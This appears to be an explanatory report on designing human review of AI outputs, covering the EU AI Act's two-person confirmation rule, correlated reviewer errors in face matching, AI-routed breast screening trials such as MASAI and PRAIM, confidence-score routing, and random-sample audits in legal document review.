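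*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the requirement sound lighter by allowing the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Neither text specifies whether the second person may see the first person's answer, so a log with two names and two times might satisfy an inspector even if the second person simply agreed with the first.

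The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. If no such law exists, a police force still needs two people to confirm a match. Lawmakers can therefore remove this protection in fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The rule generally covers systems already on the market by then only if their developers later change the design significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline for older systems.

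### What a second confirmation adds

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly accepts a false match with probability *m*. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability *m*². More generally, the probability that both accept it is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Another way to put this is that once the first reviewer has accepted a false match, the second accepts it too with probability *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.3, that is 30% when *r* is 0 but 65% when *r* is 0.5.

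The second reviewer can also block correct matches. The table shows results assuming that each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and that the correlation between their decisions is the same for both.

| | One reviewer | Both must confirm, *r* = 0 | Both must confirm, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches accepted | 30% | 9% | 19.5% |
| True matches accepted | 90% | 81% | 85.5% |

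With a correlation of 0.5, the organisation pays for twice as many reviews and gets half of the reduction in false matches. It also loses fewer true matches, because the two reviewers reject many of the same ones. (In the coding-agent experiment, where people stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, a version of the formula for unequal error rates gives a correlation of about 0.09, against a possible maximum of 0.14.)

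Even two independent confirmations don't make a match reliable if most of the software's suggestions are wrong. Suppose the software suggests 1,000 matches, of which 100 are true. A single reviewer confirms 90 true matches and 270 false ones, so only a quarter of the confirmed matches are right. Two independent reviewers both confirm 81 true matches and 81 false ones. That is much better, but police who made an arrest after every double confirmation would still arrest the wrong person half the time. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the arrests would be wrong.

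### Who can block and who can raise an alarm

When both reviewers must confirm a match, either can block it. The alternative is to accept a match if either reviewer confirms it. If two reviewers work independently and each accepts 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones, requiring both to confirm would accept 81% of true matches and 9% of false ones. Requiring only one would raise those figures to 99% and 51%.

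Whether one reviewer's judgment is enough or both must agree depends on which mistake does more harm. An airport with two people watching the same images should search a bag if either of them sees a gun, because a needless search takes only a few minutes. Police should not arrest someone when only one of two examiners sees a likeness. A passport fraud office could let either reviewer open an inquiry but require both to confirm the match before it refuses a passport.

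### How well people check face matches

An error rate of 30% is not especially pessimistic. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on a task from their own work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. When somebody applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photos for similar faces, because the same face under a different name suggests fraud. A member of staff then checks the results. In the test, staff saw an applicant's photo above eight similar faces from the passport database. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide the applicant wasn't there.

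Officers who regularly check these lists were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. Half of the lists contained the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without detecting any fraud. Seven specialist facial examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They picked the wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to say the applicant was absent when they were on the list.

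Length of service did not predict accuracy, although individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An organisation therefore can't assume that its experienced staff have the competence Article 14(5) requires, and should test them before letting them confirm matches. The test differed from real work, where fraudulent applications are rare (1 in 400, by one estimate that White and colleagues cite). As with baggage screening, staff would probably miss a larger share of matches when matches are rare.

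The test also suggests why two reviewers might make the same mistakes even if they work separately. Software that searches a huge database can find strangers who look very alike, and White and colleagues think this makes the human task harder. Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of easy false matches and 50% of hard ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. Each reviewer still accepts 30% overall, but both accept the same false match 13% of the time (the average of 0.1² and 0.5²), instead of the 9% (0.3²) expected if all false matches were equally hard. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between their errors.

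### Seeing somebody else's answer

Correlation can also arise because the second reviewer sees the first one's answer. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how much such an answer sways people. The study analysed the responses of 343 volunteers, who judged whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the experimenters attributed to a computer for some volunteers and to a human for the rest. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

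| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The effect was almost identical for human and computer labels, although volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). It may therefore be as important to hide a colleague's verdict from a reviewer as to hide the software's.

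Howard and colleagues also found that the labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but didn't make people significantly worse at telling faces apart. This is evidence against the idea that labels distract people from the faces, so telling a second reviewer to look more carefully may not remove their influence.

The effect was modest. The volunteers' rate of accepting false matches was 8 percentage points higher when the label was "same person" than when it was "different people". If a second reviewer reacted to a colleague's verdict in the same way, that alone would create a correlation of only about 0.08. The influence could well be stronger at work, because the volunteers had unlimited time and no reason to worry about contradicting a senior colleague or holding up an investigation. Matching faces together also has limits. In an earlier study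 by Dowsett and Burton, cited by Howard and colleagues, pairs benefited from working together, but did no better than their best member or fell short of what independent errors would predict.

### Double-checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have long used a two-person rule for certain medicines, in which a second nurse checks the drug before a patient receives it. Many policies say this check should be independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied how the rule works in practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, for which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital.

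Double-checking was mandatory for 3,563 of these doses, but the nurses independently checked only 36 (1%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Where double-checking was mandatory, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between a double-check and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Since nearly all of these checks were primed, the result is very weak evidence on whether independent checks work. The study does show that a policy can require a second check for years without producing an independent one. A nurse who calls a colleague over will naturally explain what needs checking, and in doing so reveal the expected answer.

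Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which it was optional, and those doses did have significantly fewer errors. People may check more carefully when they choose to, or the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful to begin with. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which is a lot of nursing time for checks of uncertain value.

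### Averaging separate judgements

Two people can also combine their opinions without discussing them. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 184 people 20 very difficult pairs of faces. Each person rated every pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Specialists and fingerprint examiners had three months to finish, while students did the test in one session. Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen people from the same group.

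Accuracy here is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the median for each group.

| Group | One person | Averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | 1.0 (four people) |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster checks | 0.87 | 0.93 (two people) |
| "Super-recognisers", with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 | 0.98 (two people) |
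| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 0.68 | 0.88 (ten people) |

Averaging helped every group, but the averaged ratings of ten students were still less accurate than those of one facial examiner. An organisation that can't find skilled reviewers won't make up for the lack of skill by adding more unskilled ones. A score of 1.0 means only that the averaged ratings separated these 20 pairs perfectly, and four examiners can still make mistakes.

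An average of the examiners' ratings reflects how confident each one was, which a yes-or-no vote does not record. If one examiner rates a pair +3 and the other −1, the average of +1 slightly favours a match, but a two-person rule would block it. Under Article 14(5), an organisation could not act on that average, because the second person has not confirmed the match. But it could ask for ratings as well as confirmations, and refuse to act when both examiners confirm a match with a rating of only +1. Confident mistakes were rare among the examiners, who gave a +3 to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people.

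Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017. The oldest performed about as well as a typical student, and the best scored 0.96, slightly above the typical examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave a median of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners. The algorithms are about a decade old, so their scores are of historical interest, but the explanation for the combined result is more lasting. Phillips and colleagues suggest that combining judgements works best when the judges approach the task differently.

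An organisation can't count its search software as one of the independent judges. The software suggested the match because it gave the face a high score, so that score adds no new evidence. A second algorithm, or a different photo of the same person, could add some.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search using documents from his lawsuit. The police had three low-resolution stills from a surveillance camera, and the records describe the image quality as "poor". The Michigan State Police nevertheless compared the thief's face with about 49 million photos, including driving licence photos.

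Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. One ranked an old licence photo of Williams ninth but did not list his current one, which was also in the database. The other, older algorithm listed neither photo. An image analyst reviewed the candidates and chose Williams, reporting several features that his photo shared with the image of the thief.

Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), a New York Times article, that investigators later showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop. She also identified him, though she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the surveillance video. Her choice added very little to the analyst's, because the software had searched millions of photos for someone who looked like the person in that video. Unsurprisingly, a viewer of the video found Williams the best likeness of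 the six.

The contractor probably wouldn't count as a trained reviewer under Article 14(5), but a trained second examiner would have had to work from the same poor image. Merino and colleagues tested 100 people on low-resolution faces. With 10 pixels between the pupils, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, yet their average confidence was 77%. At 5 pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time and still 70.7% confident. Training may not help much with such images. In an earlier study that Merino and colleagues describe, forensic experts' accuracy fell from at least 94% on the best images to about 50% on the worst.

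The candidate lists gave some reason for doubt, because one algorithm had missed Williams altogether and the other had missed his current photo. The police could also have looked for evidence unrelated to his face. Merino and colleagues count at least seven known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, and report that police in these cases often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. An alibi check by one officer would probably have protected Williams better than a second opinion on the stills.

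### Making the second check independent

A second reviewer can only work independently if the first verdict is hidden, and removing it from the screen may not be enough. If the second reviewer receives only matches that the first accepted, they can infer the first verdict on every item. The organisation should mix in some matches that the first reviewer rejected and some pairs that it knows to be false. Better still, the second reviewer could receive the original image and the full candidate list, without the first reviewer's choice. Two people who separately pick the same face out of eight provide stronger evidence than two who accept the same suggestion, though a close lookalike could still fool both.

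A manager can also use seeded pairs to estimate the correlation. Suppose each reviewer accepts 60 of 200 known false matches, and 39 of those 60 are the same for both. Then *m* is 0.3 and the share that both accept is 0.195, so *r* is 0.5. If *r* is that high, the manager should check whether the reviewers are seeing each other's answers or making mistakes on the same hard cases.

Hiding the verdict does nothing about the hard cases. For those, the second reviewer needs separate evidence, such as another photo of the person or a record of where they were at the time. Article 14(5) doesn't explicitly require this. It takes longer than a second look at the same picture, so an organisation might reserve it for matches that could lead to an arrest or another serious consequence. (The next section looks at how breast screening programmes choose which cases get a second reader.)

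The two reviewers need equal authority to block a match. A junior officer can disagree more freely by entering an answer directly in the log than by explaining to a sergeant why the sergeant's match is wrong. *Recital 73* allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers. The operator may be hoping for a result after a long search, so the other reviewer should preferably come from outside the investigation and not report to the operator.

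The organisation needs a rule for resolving disagreements. At the error rates used earlier, two independent reviewers would disagree on 42% of false matches and 18% of true ones. If they rarely disagree on difficult images, they are probably not working independently.

Letting a third person decide when two reviewers disagree weakens the protection considerably. If the third reviewer is equally skilled and independent, the share of true matches that the organisation accepts rises from 81% to about 97%, but the share of false matches it accepts rises from 9% to about 22%, which is higher than with two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. For an arrest, a disagreement should therefore stop the process unless somebody finds new evidence. For a less harmful step, such as asking a passport applicant for another document, a third opinion is a reasonable compromise.

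Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people but does not cover cases where another reviewer has already refused. The log should record refusals as well as confirmations. Otherwise an investigator could keep asking colleagues until two confirmed the match, and the record would look the same as one from a proper double check.

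## Breast screening: one reader for low risk, two for high risk

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, although they typically find cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women. A Swedish trial tested a form of two-level review with fewer readings, in which software scores each mammogram for risk and only the highest-risk ones get a second reader. Nearly 106,000 women took part, and the researchers followed them for two years to find cancers the readers had missed.

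### What the second reader adds

In standard double reading, a scan usually goes to consensus or arbitration if at least one reader finds it suspicious (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*). Radiologists then decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an older meta-analysis which found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, second readers examine almost 2,300 scans to find one extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

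The second reading is also not always independent. In Skåne, the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment and may therefore repeat more of the first reader's mistakes, as people checking face matches can. If so, removing the second reader does less harm there than it would in a programme where the two readers work separately.

### The Swedish trial

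The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran from April 2021 to December 2022. It randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, not counting a few whom the researchers later excluded. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software failed to score 368 scans, which got standard double reading.

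*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
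| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Readings fell by 44%, and detected cancers rose by 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). Sensitivity is the catch rate, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers did not recall.

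### Interval cancers and the meaning of "non-inferior"

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a normal result. It resembles an error found after an organisation has released an output, but it isn't always the reader's fault. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed eight of the cancers. They saw no sign of cancer on 19 of the scans and faint signs on the rest.

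MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Here the margin was 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper limit is below 1.20. Since the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that the method reduced interval cancers.

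That range runs from about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to about three more. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

The size of the margin was a judgement about how much the saving in work was worth. Lång and colleagues say they considered both workload and interval cancers when they set the margin. A programme with plenty of radiologists might not accept the risk of three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

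The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Gommers and colleagues' figures match the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were detected at screening (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without). Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers detected at screening, which the calculation counts as successes even if some would never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. This is encouraging, but later screening rounds will show more clearly how much the women benefited.

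### The AI did more than route scans

The software chose the number of readers and also helped them read the scans. Radiologists could see the risk score of every scan. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, but had instructions to examine the scan before turning the marks on. The researchers told them to recall women whose scans were in roughly the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists still used their own judgement, and recalled only 39% of these women.

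MASAI compared this whole package with double reading, so it can't isolate the effect of routing. Removing the second reader from nine scans in ten probably wouldn't increase detection, and the older meta-analysis suggests that doing so would slightly reduce detection. The marks and scores probably more than made up for the missing reader.

Routing may still have helped indirectly, by putting most of the cancers in one list. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that one in 14 scans on the high-risk, double-reading list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,000 on the low-risk, single-reading list. Radiologists, like airport screeners, raise fewer alarms when targets are rare, so Lång's team expected readers who knew a scan's risk level to miss fewer cancers on the high-risk list and raise fewer false alarms on the low-risk one.

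A trial could separate these effects by adding two more groups, one with routing but no marks or visible scores, and another with marks and scores but two readers for every scan. Until someone runs such a trial, an organisation that copies only the routing should expect to miss some errors that its second reviewers used to catch, and shouldn't expect to catch 29% more errors overall.

### From readings saved to hours saved

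Suppose a programme has 1,000 scans and sends 10% of them to two readers. The other 900 need one reading each and the 100 need two, making 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a saving of 45%. In general, if a share *q* of the scans gets two readings,

saving = (1 − *q*)/2.

The saving can never exceed half, because every scan still needs one reader.

The trial's 44% saving is close to this estimate partly by coincidence. The software was set to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial scored 10. That alone would have raised the saving above 45%. But the researchers also counted readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess difficult scans, and AI did not reduce the number of meetings.

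| Readings | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second reader | 4,168 | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings (two readers each) | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Total | 61,257 | 109,660 |

(These sums differ from the published totals by fewer than 40 readings. The 4,168 second readings include the scans that the software couldn't score.)

An organisation should count arbitration in the same way. If it removes easy second checks but still has to settle as many disputes, it will save less than the amount the simple formula gives.

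The percentage of reading time saved is probably smaller than the percentage of readings saved, because low-risk scans probably take less time than average. Lång's team didn't measure the time saved, but estimated that, at 50 scans an hour, the reduction in the interim analysis would free one radiologist for 4.6 months. In the German study described below, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on scans that software had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. If those times applied to the low-risk and high-risk scans in the example of 1,000, double reading would take 23.2 hours and the routed scheme 13.5, a saving of 42%. That is close to the 45% reduction in readings, but the gap would be larger in a claims office where a risky file takes ten times as long as a routine one.

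### The German alternative: keep both readers and add an alert

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, kept both readers when it added AI. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and either could choose to use the software. It labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in the worklist and provided a "safety net" for those it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these suspicious scans without help, and the software raised an alert only if the radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious. It then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

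In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. They accepted it for 1,077 women, 204 of whom had cancer. Radiologists therefore saw an alert on fewer than one scan in 100, and found about one cancer for every 11 alerts they saw. Both figures are far better than those for a coding agent's permission prompts, which appear constantly and almost always concern harmless actions.

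After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The AI group's recall rate was slightly lower. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the difference in detection. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the other reader might have spotted some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

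PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom feature they wanted for suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

The study is sometimes cited for a much larger saving, 56.7%, but that figure describes a hypothetical scheme in which nobody reads the scans labelled normal. In the study, radiologists read all of those scans and found 20 cancers among the ones in the AI group. An organisation that wants to catch more errors could copy the safety net, while one that is short of reviewers needs something closer to MASAI. An organisation could also combine the two, since a single reader can receive an alert as easily as one of a pair.

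### When the score is confidently wrong

The weakness of risk routing is that errors rated as safe get less scrutiny, and this matters more when the risk score predicts errors poorly. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of errors and two catch 90%, and an organisation sends the 10% of outputs rated riskiest to two reviewers. The overall catch rate depends on what share of the errors is in that 10%.

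| Share of errors scored as high-risk | Overall catch rate | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 45% |
| 50% | 80% | 45% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 72% | 45% |

The saving is the same in every row. A manager who looks only at workload can't distinguish a good score from a random one.

In MASAI's interim analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group (85%) had a score of 10. This count excludes undetected cancers, which may have had lower scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Radiologists had already missed them once, so a second reader might not have helped.

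Some groups may be at particular risk. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips and found that an AI tool had given a low score to 8 of 18 scans that preceded an interval cancer. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to check scores separately for unusual cases.

The score at which scans go to two readers is also a choice. In MASAI's interim analysis, 30 of the 36 cancers detected on the single-reading list were in scans scoring 8 or 9. If those scans had also gone to two readers, only six detected cancers would have remained on the single-reading list, among about 30,000 scans. The saving, by the simple formula, would have fallen from 46% to 38%.

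A low score could also make the remaining reader less careful. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 scans labelled normal. In the control group, where the software assigned the same label but no reader saw it, they found cancer in 2.3 of every 10,000. The counts are small (20 and 25 cancers), and radiologists may have moved scans that worried them into their usual viewer. Still, an organisation should test whether a "low-risk" label makes its reviewers miss more errors, for example by placing the same seeded errors under different labels.

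### One threshold, eight different queues

Transpara's developers trained it to estimate the risk of cancer. Many organisations have no such tool and instead use the confidence score of the model whose outputs they are reviewing. Relying on that score is riskier, because a model that misreads a document can still give its wrong answer a high score.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this kind of routing on a public-sector task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight ways of setting up the task, such as asking for the label alone or for step-by-step reasoning first. Depending on the setup, 68.2% to 70.3% of the labels matched those of human coders, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer any of them.

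Yorke then applied one rule to all eight, under which any output that scored below 0.99 would go to a human reviewer. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In an office handling 1,000 outputs a week, reviewers would have from 9 to 410 to check.

In the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human labels. The score was therefore informative, but about a third of the outputs that differed from the human labels would still have gone unreviewed. With step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only 0.9% of the outputs, and nearly all of those that differed from the human labels would have gone unreviewed.

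Yorke's procedure took the score from one point in the model's output, and when the model reasoned before answering, that point could come before the final answer. The very high scores may therefore come from a measurement fault rather than from reasoning making the model overconfident. The danger for an organisation is much the same, because it could make this mistake itself and notice only that the review queue was short. The experiment used one model and one task, some of the human labels are debatable, and no reviewers took part.

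Comparing several AI answers and reviewing only the disagreements would not have solved the problem. All eight setups agreed on the label for each of 908 questions, but their label differed from the human coders' on 191 of those. The setups all used the same model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Following up the low-risk cases

Researchers in Sweden could compare interval cancers because a cancer registry records diagnoses whether or not the patient complains. Most organisations have no comparable record, so they need to look deliberately for errors among their low-risk outputs.

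The most direct check is to give a random sample of low-risk outputs the full high-risk review. The second reviewer should see neither the score nor the first reviewer's verdict. An organisation can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common, but it should include some outputs with the lowest risk scores, since confident mistakes will be among them. The next section covers sample size. The organisation should also trace later complaints, corrections and reversals back to the original score. For each error, it should ask whether the score was wrong, the reviewer missed something visible, or nobody could have known at the time.

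Reviewers also need a way to move a low-risk case up to the heavier review. In MASAI's interim analysis, about a quarter of recalls from the single-reading list were due to symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. The score came from the images, so it could not take account of what she said. Other organisations could require the heavier review whenever certain facts are present, such as a customer's report of serious harm. An output without a score should also get the heavier review, as the 368 unscored mammograms did.

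Finally, somebody should monitor the share of outputs at each risk level, because it will often change before anyone finds an error. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran on live cases at 12 sites in England's health service, the data differed enough from earlier data that the team had to reset its threshold. Software updates can have a similar effect, and PRAIM's AI models changed three times during the study. Lång's team is keeping the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on scans with known outcomes. Any organisation can do the same by keeping a few hundred past cases, including errors that the old score rated as safe, and running each updated model on them before using it to assign one reviewer or two.

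## Document review in lawsuits: auditing by random sample

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, because the women develop symptoms. Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence rarely get such feedback. If they discard an important email, the other side doesn't know it exists and can't complain. Lawyers have therefore developed methods that use a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how much the review missed. Other organisations can use the same methods for spot audits of AI outputs.

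### How software sorts the documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents on particular subjects. Lawyers call a document that matches a request "responsive", which roughly means relevant. Reading every document is practical only in the smallest cases, according to Grossman and Cormack, so lawyers have traditionally used keywords to exclude part of the collection. They presume that the excluded documents, called the "null set", are irrelevant.

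Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses machine learning for the same purpose. Lawyers label some documents, the software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and reviewers read down the ranking to a cut-off point. In a later version called continuous learning, the software updates its ranking as reviewers work, and they stop when they are finding few relevant documents. A language model needs no labelled examples because it compares each document with written instructions. It gives a classification with reasons and quotations.

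These methods usually leave a large pile of documents that nobody has read. In an elusion test, someone checks a random sample from this pile to estimate *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, so it corresponds to a reviewer's catch rate.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A January 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out a detailed plan for such a test. Maura Grossman, the special master who helped the court manage the case, signed it. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), who specialise in electronic evidence, noted that the order had received significant attention in their field.

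Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it divides the collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each:

- 500 documents that the review identified as relevant
- 500 documents that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software excluded, so that nobody read them

If people read the whole collection, the last group doesn't exist and the party samples 2,500 of the documents they rejected.

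The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. This expert labels each one without knowing which group it came from or what anyone decided earlier. The expert may have worked on the original review, so the check is blind but not fully independent.

Next, the party scales up the results. The table's group sizes and findings are invented, but the sample sizes and method come from the order.

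| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Implied total relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Excluded by software | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

The review found about 45,000 of 55,000 relevant documents, so its recall is about 82%, with a 95% range of roughly 76% to 87%.

The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't make it a pass mark. The other side receives the expert's decisions and copies of any relevant documents in the sample that it hasn't already been given, unless they are legally privileged. It can then check whether the review missed only near-duplicates or something new and important, since high recall doesn't excuse missing crucial evidence.

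### Auditing what people rejected

If the party in the example had tested only the documents that the software excluded, it would have missed the 5,000 relevant documents that people rejected and so estimated recall at 90%.

A study published in June 2026 by the law firm Redgrave suggests that these human rejections can be the larger problem. It compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A 24-person team using older machine-learning software found 64% of the relevant documents, while Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, found 88% (Cameron, *Gen AI TAR*). But Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, objected that the comparison was unequal because people could reject documents that the older software had selected, while nobody filtered the language model's selections. With the same human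 filter, the language model's recall would have been 59.5%.

These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert judged 73 relevant. The percentages imply that the older software passed 71 of the 73 to the human reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. An elusion test of the software's discards would therefore have detected only two of the 26 misses. But the software passed on about three-quarters of the collection, so it had little opportunity to miss relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman favour a rival method that they developed, but that doesn't affect these counts.

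An organisation that reviews AI outputs should likewise audit both the outputs its reviewers approve and the ones they reject. Suppose a reviewer rejects 20 of 1,000 outputs, and an audit shows that about 10 of the 980 approved outputs are wrong. If all 20 rejected outputs were wrong, the reviewer caught 67% of the wrong outputs. If only 10 were, the reviewer caught 50% and raised ten false alarms. An organisation that audits only the approved outputs can't tell which of these happened.

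### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose a review found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. An auditor checks a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds that 15 are relevant. That is 1%, so the review probably missed about 1,000 relevant documents, and

recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%.

The 95% interval for 15 out of 1,500 runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, or from 560 to 1,640 missed documents, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 94% if all 9,000 documents really are relevant. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many checks. The size of the pile hardly affects the interval for elusion, which would be almost the same if the party had discarded ten million documents and the sample had still found 15 out of 1,500.

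A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the same review had found only 1,000 relevant documents, missing another 1,000 would have meant recall of 50%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5% elusion corresponds to recall of only 55%. Similarly, a 1% error rate in AI outputs after review means that review removed most of the errors if 10% of outputs were wrong beforehand, but few of them if 1.1% were.

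The uncertainty is greater when relevant documents are rare. In another of their examples, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and an auditor finds 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded ones. They estimate recall at 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the total number of relevant documents as known, although it was estimated from an earlier sample.

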